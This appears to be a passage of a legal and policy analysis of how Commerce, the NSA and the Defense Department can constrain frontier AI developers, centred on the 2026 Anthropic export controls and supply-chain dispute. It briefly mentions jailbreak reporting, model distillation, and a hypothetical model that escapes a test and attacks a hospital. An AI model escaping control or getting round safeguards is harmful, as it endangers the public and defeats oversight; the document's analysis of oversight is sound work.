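Lutnick credited BIS when he lifted the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing the bureau's evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches someone who should not have it. But when a member of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, in July whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he answered that assessment was the job of the testing center at NIST (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department therefore had legal power in BIS and testers in the center, which together give it a much better claim to oversee frontier AI than either would alone.

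The models also came back with conditions. In a letter of 30 June seen by Reuters (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to report malicious activity and to work with the government on protocols for Fable and Mythos, as well as future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

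Anthropic published a fuller list of its own commitments:

- Government testers get early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- The company tells the government quickly about significant jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, and about patterns of misuse.
- It provides staff and computing power for joint research.
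- It works with the government and other developers toward a shared voluntary standard.

A regulator would usually need a statute to demand early access to a company's future products. The Commerce Department got Anthropic to promise it in less than three weeks, when the company had filed for a stock market listing and needed its best product back. Some of this was not new, because Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years. But that work had been purely voluntary, and Anthropic now does it under the threat of another letter.

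The threat also changes how other companies see the rest of the government's AI policy. The letter arrived ten days after Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review of new models. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an opinion piece against the shutdown, points out that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing in that review. That disclaimer limited only what the order authorized, so Lutnick could still use export powers that Congress had granted in 2018. Kessler told the House that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. OpenAI said on 26 June that it had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

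### How an is-informed letter works

Export controls usually start with a public list. BIS gives a type of product a classification number and publishes the rules for it, and every exporter can look up whether it needs a license. Lutnick instead used an is-informed letter, a private notice telling one company that it now needs a license for a named export. The process has five steps:

1. BIS decides that certain exports carry a risk covered by its rules, such as use by a foreign military intelligence service.
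2. It writes to the company, naming the product and the people or places that now require a license. It does not have to publish a proposal or invite comments first.
3. The requirement applies immediately. The company has to stop those exports or apply for a license, and it risks penalties if it carries on without one.
4. If the company applies, the State, Defense and Energy departments review the application alongside BIS.
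5. BIS can later narrow the requirement, withdraw it or replace it with a public rule.

The other departments have a say in license applications, but Commerce does not need their approval to send the letter that makes a license necessary. Kessler confirmed that no interagency review preceded the Anthropic letter and said none was required. The lack of review lets Commerce act very quickly, but it also removes a check when the damage to a company is greatest. Anthropic's models came back through negotiations and two more letters from Lutnick.

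BIS had used these letters fairly regularly before, mostly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* describes that practice and calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented. The Anthropic letter covered nearly everyone in the world and applied to a product that had needed no license until that evening.

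One of the two legal provisions Lutnick cited is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (15 C.F.R. 744.22), according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The provision lets BIS tell a person that specific exports of any item need a license. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's ban also applied to people outside those countries, such as a teacher in Norway, and he did not identify any military intelligence use that the models made possible.

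The other provision, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, which describes a frontier model fairly well, and it is not limited to military intelligence. But it only covers exports, so Commerce could use it to order a model offline only if giving somebody access to the model counts as exporting it.

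Members of Congress asked the department to provide, within a week, a full list of the legal powers behind the order and an explanation of how it would evaluate models in future (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

Exporting usually means sending something out of the country. US law also recognizes a "deemed export", which happens when someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled chip design to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law can treat the design as having gone to China. For Lutnick's ban to work, a similar release has to occur when a person types a question into Fable 5 and reads the answer.

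Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers what the government might be controlling. The easiest case is the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. But ordinary users never receive the weights, so controlling the weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, who might include the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

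The government could instead argue that it is controlling the model's answers. Under the export rules, "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled product, so instructions for building a restricted hacking tool might qualify, and the user plainly receives those. But Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole and did not mention any type of answer. A ban on dangerous answers also wouldn't explain why a French lawyer could no longer use Fable 5 to summarize a contract, unless the safeguards were so weak that nobody could separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. The two sides disagreed about whether the safeguards were that weak.

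That leaves access to the running model, which the letter cut off. The Harvard Law Review essay makes a strong case that access alone is not a release. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Someone using Fable 5 sends text to a computer that Anthropic controls and gets text back, without seeing the code or the weights.

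In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein infers that the House thought existing law did not clearly cover such use. The inference isn't conclusive, because a bill can also confirm a power that an agency already has. But BIS had argued for the bill, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and would find that awkward to explain in court if it claimed to have the power already. The bill had not become law by mid-November.

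The government's best reply is to point to distillation, which means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. This lets a rival copy some of the model's abilities without access to its weights. Anthropic has repeatedly accused foreign AI companies, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models, so it would struggle to argue in court that the risk isn't real.

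The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing chatbots to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which is converted into object code that computers can run but people mostly can't read. The rules on deemed exports exclude object code, even though an expert can sometimes work backward from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make a chatbot a release.

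This is a good argument, but the comparison isn't perfect. Distillation can be automated and, by Anthropic's account, has already worked. A judge who cared about the law's purpose might give that more weight than the essay does. Even so, distillation takes enormous numbers of questions, so it would justify limits on heavy or suspicious use much more easily than a ban on every foreigner who asks even one question.

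The government could also argue that it needed a worldwide ban because a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account through a company in another country. This would connect the broad ban to the narrow provision on military intelligence, and it would fit Lutnick's later comments about diversion risks. But almost any online service could be diverted this way. If the argument worked for Fable 5, BIS could require a license for foreign use of most kinds of powerful software.

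Anthropic might also have relied on the export rules' exception for published software, which covers software that has been widely disseminated. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people had been given Fable 5. If giving people access to a model counts as releasing it, Anthropic had arguably already published Fable 5. The Commerce Department could reply that those people received access to a service, not a copy of the software, but then there would have been no release to control. The exception would help Anthropic much less with Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

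Other laws would not have easily solved the administration's problem. The emergency powers law behind the Treasury Department's sanctions, for example, is broader than export law in some respects, and Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia. But that law bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, and Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

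Given these arguments, a court that looked closely at the order would probably have trouble upholding the ban on ordinary users. A narrower ban on foreign employees handling the weights would be much more likely to survive review.

No judge ruled on whether the Commerce Department could order a model offline. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June. Its case, *Legion Legaltech v. United States*, included the claim that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reported that Legion employed Canadian developers in Canada and called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential". *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that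 Legion had voluntarily dropped the case after the department withdrew the controls.

The same thing could easily happen again. A company that receives a letter wants its product back online quickly, so it has good reason to negotiate. If it succeeds, its customers no longer have a reason to sue. The department can then repeatedly use a power it may not have, without having to defend it in court.

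### What an export ban cannot stop

Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American. A company that checked every user's nationality could comply with the same letter and keep serving American citizens and permanent residents in the United States. The June order gives developers a reason to build such checks, and as more of them do, the department will have less power to take a model completely offline.

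Export law is also a poor tool when the danger doesn't involve foreigners. Suppose a model damages American networks while its developer is testing it, or an American uses it to attack a hospital in Ohio. BIS could restrict the developer's foreign staff and customers, but an export license requirement would not force the company to stop training the model or let an inspector into its offices. By contrast, the offshore drilling regulator can suspend dangerous work no matter who is doing it.

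Open-weight models are even harder to control this way. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, BIS can't retrieve the copies by sending the developer a letter, and the exception for published software would probably protect later downloads. A letter also gives BIS little leverage over a Chinese developer that releases its model from China. The power therefore works best against an American company that runs its model on its own servers and wants to stay on good terms with the government, such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

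### BIS's resources and its actions since June

BIS has far more money than the department's testing center. S&P Global reported that BIS wanted to raise its enforcement funding from $122 million to $301 million, and even the lower figure is about 12 times the center's whole annual budget. But export enforcement mostly means finding out whether companies have shipped controlled products to the wrong customers, and it is unclear how many BIS employees could judge the safety of an AI model.

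Sending a letter takes very few people, which helps explain how the department could act three days after Anthropic released the models. Writing rules and enforcing them for years takes more people, and the bureau's recent record on that work is weaker. As of July, it had added no one to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to Center for Strategic and International Studies figures cited by S&P Global. At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing public rules. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

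No second letter of this kind to an AI developer has become public, even after the AI incidents later that summer. This is only moderate evidence that BIS did not send one, because the letters are private and the public learned of the first from Anthropic. BIS could have sent a narrow letter about a few foreign customers without the public finding out, though people would almost certainly have noticed if it had forced another popular model off the market.

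On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced an interim rule that expands its claimed authority over remote access to chips, but not to models. The rule aims to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from getting around chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips abroad if they know the chips are going to a data center that provides more than a set amount of computing power to such companies. WilmerHale noted that this departs from the bureau's earlier advice that providing computing capacity is a service outside the export rules.

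The new rule gives the department a somewhat better precedent for controlling a service people use remotely, but it still depends on physical chips that have left the United States. Someone abroad who uses a model running in Virginia has not received any chips, so the rule does not settle whether answering that person's prompts is an export.

BIS also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own regulation, and WilmerHale took it as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The statement suggests that other parts of the government can decide how BIS uses its powers.

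The November rule also formally ended a Biden-era control on model weights, which BIS had said in May 2025 it would rescind. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) dates the change to 19 November. The department has therefore given up a public rule on model weights, the kind of export control that best fits an AI model, but has kept the private letter, whose legal basis is much weaker.

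## What power does the NSA have over new models?

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, of 2 June, clearly gives the NSA the job of deciding which AI models count as serious hacking tools. But the NSA can't make a company hand over a model, fix it or delay its release. The Commerce Department did force Anthropic to act, though the department's legal authority to do so was doubtful.

### What section 3 sets up

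The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave officials 60 days to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework for developers to show the government their models before release.

The order calls the test a "benchmarking process". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, like those that Commerce's testing center ran on GLM-5.2. The officials also had to choose a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The order gives no score or list of abilities, and developers can't look them up because the benchmark is classified. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the arrangement but accepts that secrecy keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A secret test is also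 less likely to leak into training data and inflate the scores.

The director of the NSA makes the final decision, but the order is slightly ambiguous about what that decision covers. Read literally, the order lets the director determine the threshold. Hickok and the law firm Ropes & Gray both take it to mean that the director also decides which models cross the threshold. The difference is small if the benchmark produces one clear score, because the choice of threshold then largely determines which models cross it. It would matter more for a borderline model whose score depended on the tools or computing power that testers gave it.

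| Official or agency | Building the test and the framework | Deciding what counts as a covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| NSA, for the Defense Department | Joint lead | Its director decides |
| CISA, for the Department of Homeland Security | Joint lead | Consulted |
| Treasury Department | Joint lead | Not named |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted | Consulted |
| President's science and technology adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
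| Commerce Department, through NIST | Consulted | Not named |

Commerce got a limited role, considering how much testing its center had already done. NIST can advise on the design of the test, but the NSA director doesn't have to consult it on the result. In May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that the spy agencies and Commerce disagreed over who should evaluate models. Some in Congress wanted both to be involved. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the spy agencies not to have early access, but also wanted a role for Commerce, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

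Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as banks or power companies that need time to fix their software. This period therefore ends at the first limited release, which may come weeks before the public one.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. That disclaimer left Commerce free to use its export powers against Anthropic. Trump could drop it in another order, but he would still need a statute that let the government compel companies, because an executive order can't create that power by itself.

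### A model's path through the review

Suppose a company plans to give a new model to selected partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April.

| Date | What happens | Can the company decline? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January | The company asks the government whether its unfinished model is above the threshold | Yes, it can choose not to ask |
| 20 January | The NSA tests the model and finds that it is | It can refuse to supply the model, but it has no vote on the result |
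| 30 January | The company gives the government 30 days of access | Yes, or it can offer fewer days |
| February | The company and the government choose the trusted partners | Yes, it can choose them alone |
| 1 March | The partners receive the model | The company needs no permission to go ahead |
| 1 April | The public receives the model | The company needs no permission to go ahead |

The NSA can test a model that anyone can buy or download, but it can't easily test an unreleased model that the company keeps on its own servers. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) is therefore only partly right that developers can't opt out of the benchmark. It quotes Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, on the developer's complaint: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." But a company that declines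 at the start can usually put off the label until after release, when an early review is no longer possible.

The label itself imposes no fine or duty. But the company may never see the assessment behind it, because the order requires officials to share assessments only "as appropriate". The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

Choosing the partners could cause more trouble. If a bank gets a powerful model a month before its competitors, it can find and fix its own weaknesses first. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out that the order has no criteria for selecting partners. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that officials could use this role against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier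 models*.

How voluntary the rest is depends on what happens to a company that refuses. Ropes & Gray expects that if participation is broad, companies will come to feel they have to follow the framework. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) already calls it a "de facto" licensing system. That goes further than the public evidence, since no company has publicly refused and then suffered for it. But Commerce has already reminded developers that it has other tools if they don't cooperate. If the NSA director found that a model was a dangerous hacking tool, Commerce would also have a better reason for an export letter than the one it gave Anthropic in June, though the legal doubts about such letters would remain.

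### The draft that Trump refused to sign

The Trump administration considered several versions of a safety review for new AI models in the spring. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. According to Tom's Hardware, one early unsigned draft would have required vetting before release.

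By the time Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May, the review was voluntary, but it reportedly gave the government 90 days with each model. He called off the signing hours beforehand, after last-minute lobbying by technology leaders, according to The Record's *NSA selects new leads for cyber posts*. Trump said he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The order he signed twelve days later cut the review period to 30 days. David Sacks called the shorter period a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

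A company that releases four major models a year has about 91 days between them, so a 90-day review would have ended around the time the next model was ready. A 30-day review can run alongside the company's own final tests, but it leaves less time to find a problem and much less time to fix one.

The draft that Trump rejected made the NSA responsible for classified evaluations. Industry won a shorter review in the rewritten version, but the NSA kept that role.

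### The framework nobody can read

The officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but the White House did not publish it. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a briefing for companies that month. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cited a Politico report that the review would cover only US developers' top-tier products and exempt cheaper software.

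The White House also told developers that it would exempt open-weight models, but the order contains no such exception. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants American open models to spread worldwide, which a review could slow. But a review before release is most useful for these models, because nobody can recall them afterward. Smaller developers also have less information about what the government expects. Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favors the large companies that have read the rules.

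The exemptions matter more because cheap and open models can be close behind the leaders. GLM-5.2, for example, matched the cyber skills of an American model only four months older. An American open model with similar abilities would apparently not go through the review.

Neither the companies nor the government have to disclose participation or results, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published in September, so it is hard to establish which companies take part. OpenAI appears to be the only developer to have publicly confirmed a submission. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". He also spoke of working with the "safety institutes" in the United States and Britain, so it is unclear how much of that testing the NSA did and how much Commerce's center did. The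 five developers with testing agreements at Commerce are likely participants, but those agreements don't commit them to the NSA's process.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But Cairncross's office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, from around the start of November.

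### The NSA's AI center

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the agency's AI Security Center in 2023. It is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, to match the administration's vocabulary. According to the NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the center's mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. This differs from judging commercial models on behalf of the public. The center does have experience with industry, because it is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies.

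The center's staff numbers do not appear to be public. Its publications are mostly about securing AI systems and keeping rivals from copying them. In May the NSA (2026) released the center's guidance on the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting AI models to other software. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused Chinese companies of copying American models by distillation on an industrial scale. The center also supplies most of the technical expertise for a task force that is working out how to run commercial models safely on the most secret military networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

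Money is a smaller problem for the NSA than for Commerce. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reported a secret $9 billion request for advanced chips, 900 times the annual budget of Commerce's center. However, the money is for several agencies to run AI, and testing models is only one use. The request also reflects a weakness, as The Next Web reported that a chip shortage had left spy agencies unable to fully install or test the latest models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order itself came with no new money.

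The NSA is also reorganizing. General Joshua Rudd, who became director in March, plans five new mission centers, including one for AI. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the work would begin in October. *NSA to Undergo Massive, 'Aggressive' Restructuring to Focus on China and AI* (RedState, 2026), relaying another outlet's story, gives mid-January 2027 as the date for full operation. A major incident before then would occur while the agency was still reorganizing.

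### Where the NSA fits and where it doesn't

The NSA is probably the best-qualified federal agency to judge whether a model can break into a well-defended network. It breaks into such networks itself, and it knows about flaws and foreign operations that civilian testers may never hear about. It is also one of the few agencies with enough expertise in encryption to judge credibly how serious a threat to it is. In December, after AI companies reported discoveries that could weaken some encryption, the NSA told agencies with national security systems to upgrade, and to isolate systems they couldn't fix at once. With CISA and the National Cyber Director's office, it also judged that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

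The same expertise gives the NSA a reason to want the models it reviews for its own use. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The agency already uses Anthropic's Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and to see how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. The NSA should therefore report a model that is very good at hacking as a danger, but it would also like to use that model itself. The order requires "appropriate" limits on how the government uses a model it receives for review, but those limits are presumably in the unpublished framework. A developer worried about how the government would use its model might offer less access, which would make the review worse.

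The order covers only cyber capabilities, so biological risk is outside the NSA's assignment. A model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a dangerous virus would not meet the definition of a covered frontier model. The danger is plausible, since Anthropic said in September that it had shut down several efforts to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. The president could add biology to the order, but the NSA would then have to borrow scientists from agencies that already work on biological risks.

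The NSA is even less suited to handling consumer harm. Biometric Update's *Trump's frontier AI plan leaves public safeguards unanswered* notes that the order is based on national security and adds no new protections for consumers or civil rights. If a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous medical advice, an investigator would need the conversation, and many parents would hesitate to send it to an agency that collects foreign communications. The NSA's lawyers might also hesitate, because the law limits what the agency may do with Americans' data.

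A permanent regulator would also have to write rules in public. Federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and explain the final version, and a company can challenge the result in court. The NSA's threshold went through none of this. A separate objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it. Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that foreign developers may not want to give their models to an American spy agency. The NSA could publish a simpler unclassified standard and keep its detailed tests secret, so that companies would know what to aim for but attackers wouldn't learn what the government can detect.

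## What could the Defense Department compel AI companies to do?

The Defense Department can stop buying a company's models and make its contractors stop using them on military work. Under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for mobilizing industry, it can also put its orders ahead of other customers'. But it can't inspect a developer that has no contract with it, and it has no clear power to make any developer withdraw a model or stop training one. In 2026 it used its buying power against Anthropic, but the company still did not accept its terms.

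### The dispute over two restrictions

US defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025, the Defense Department's AI office gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and xAI also won contracts, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic forms new security council to help secure AI's place in government*. Anthropic let the military use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analyzing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

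The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how those two restrictions led to a lawsuit. In fall 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not anticipate how much surveillance AI makes possible. The department answered that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

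On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions, which would treat Claude as essential even though the label would treat it as too dangerous to use.

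Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on 3 March, under two statutes.

| Action | Who had to comply | What they had to stop | Position in late November 2026 |
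|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | All federal agencies | Using any Anthropic technology | A California judge ruled it unlawful |
| Hegseth's post | Every military contractor, supplier and partner | Any commercial activity with Anthropic | The same judge ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Suppliers of the department's national security systems | Providing Anthropic products for those systems | The same judge ruled it unlawful |
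| Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | The department and its contractors | Using Anthropic products in work for the department | In force after an appeals court upheld it |

The designation still in force is much narrower than Hegseth's post. An engineering firm can't use Claude to write software for an Air Force radar, but it can use Claude in its work for a commercial airline. It is less clear whether the firm could keep a Claude-based payroll program that pays the radar engineers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* predicts that some contractors will avoid the question by dropping Anthropic's products entirely. Anthropic could therefore lose more sales than the ban itself prohibits.

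### Why two courts disagreed

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. The government had conceded that Anthropic has no back door into a model once the military is running it. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Two days after the date on the memo, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Anthropic about the contract.

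Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The memo had listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his view that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

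The courts disagreed about the statutes mostly because the statutes are worded differently, and the D.C. Circuit majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions on that point. The courts also disagreed about the government's motive. The D.C. Circuit decided that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements, had caused the ban. The majority noted that the department kept seeking a deal after the company published articles calling for limits on AI.

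Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, the dissenter, argued that "manipulate" should mean deceptive or subversive conduct because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" in the statute. Her reading has a practical advantage because the majority's, as National Law Review points out, could treat any software company that can cut off nonpaying customers as a supply chain risk. The majority's reading could also cover any frontier model trained to refuse requests, and all the leading developers train their models to do so.

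The majority's facts are also open to question. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the judges relied partly on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push updates. But undisputed evidence before Lin showed that Anthropic can't alter a deployed Claude model and has to train a new one to replace it. The department and its cloud providers test each replacement before using it.

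Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta was among the request's supporters. The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). But three cases is a small number, and appeals courts reject most such requests.

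### How much leverage a customer has

The canceled agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, a small amount for a company with a reported valuation above $900 billion. The D.C. Circuit observed that Anthropic's value had risen sharply since the ban. Anthropic presented evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, mostly because other companies might avoid it. Even so, it chose to fight two lawsuits rather than remove the two restrictions.

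The department also needs the companies' products, which makes it harder to hurt them with a boycott. The NSA, which is part of the department, had reportedly begun using Anthropic's Mythos by April, only weeks after the department declared Anthropic a risk.

Purchasing works better for setting conditions in advance. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. After a serious incident, he could also use contracts to require developers to report dangerous behavior promptly or host military inspectors in their offices. He wouldn't need a new law, and companies that sell to the military could be under the new terms within months.

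But a company can turn the contract down, and the clause would cover only what the company agreed to, which might be the version of a model that it sells to the military. If a model that OpenAI had never sold to anyone escaped from a test and attacked a hospital, the department could threaten OpenAI's other contracts, but it couldn't use them to take control of the escaped model.

### The Defense Production Act

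The Act lets the government place "rated" orders, which a company must accept and fill before its ordinary ones. Suppose a cloud company has promised 10,000 chips' worth of computing to a film studio, and the Defense Department places a rated order for 4,000. The department gets its 4,000 first, and the studio can't win damages for the delay. After an AI incident, the department could use such an order to quickly get computing power or a developer's security services.

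It is less clear that a rated order could have given Hegseth what he wanted from Anthropic. The Commerce Department's rules let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it didn't sell an unrestricted Claude. The Defense Department could have replied that it wanted the same software, since the restrictions on surveillance and weapons were only promises in a contract and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. That reply is fairly good for the contract terms but much weaker for any refusals Anthropic had trained into the model, because removing those means making a different product. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court has decided the question. Lin did use the threat against him, reasoning that a company he considered essential was unlikely to be a saboteur.

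The Act also lets the government decide who gets materials, services and facilities. Presidents have seldom used this power since the Korean War, though the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to keep masks and other medical supplies in the country. In principle, the government could reserve so much of a developer's computing power that a dangerous training run had to stop. This use would be legally doubtful because Congress wrote the Act to get things made, and a company whose data center was left idle would have a strong case in court. The government also has to find that a product is scarce and essential to national defense before it can control the product's general distribution in the civilian market.

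The power to demand information is probably the most useful one after an incident, and the only part of the Act that the government has used on AI developers. President Biden's 2023 order used it to require reports from companies training very large models, including their safety test results. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had begun compelling those reports. The Commerce Department then proposed a rule for regular reporting but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order.

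The Commerce Department holds most of the priority and allocation powers over the AI industry, rather than the Defense Department. President Obama's 2012 executive order, which is still in force, divides these powers by type of resource. The Energy Department handles energy, the Department of Health and Human Services handles health resources, and Commerce handles nearly everything not assigned to another department, which would include computing. Commerce lets Defense put priority ratings on Defense's own orders, but Defense would need Commerce's help or a new delegation from the president to allocate a company's data centers.

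A president can make that change with a memo. In June 2026, Trump authorized Hegseth under the Act to set up voluntary agreements among munitions makers, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. These agreements let competitors cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. AI companies could use one to share details of a dangerous flaw or to delay their releases together. But they would have to join willingly, and the munitions plan took nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*.

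The Trump administration already reads the Act broadly. In April Trump cleared the Energy Department to use loans and purchases under the Act for coal, gas, oil and the electric grid (Mondaq, *New Defense Production Act Presidential Determinations Authorize Department Of Energy Action*). By October the money was also supporting a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defense. These precedents would help Hegseth only a little, because paying an industry to expand is much easier to defend in court than forcing a company to change its product.

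The Act's main powers are also temporary. In early September Congress passed a stopgap law that extended several expiring programs, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump*. One of them was "defense production", which almost certainly means this Act. The extension runs to 11 December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, the government loses the rated orders, the allocations and the power to demand information. The authority for voluntary agreements is permanent, but it doesn't let the government compel companies to do anything.

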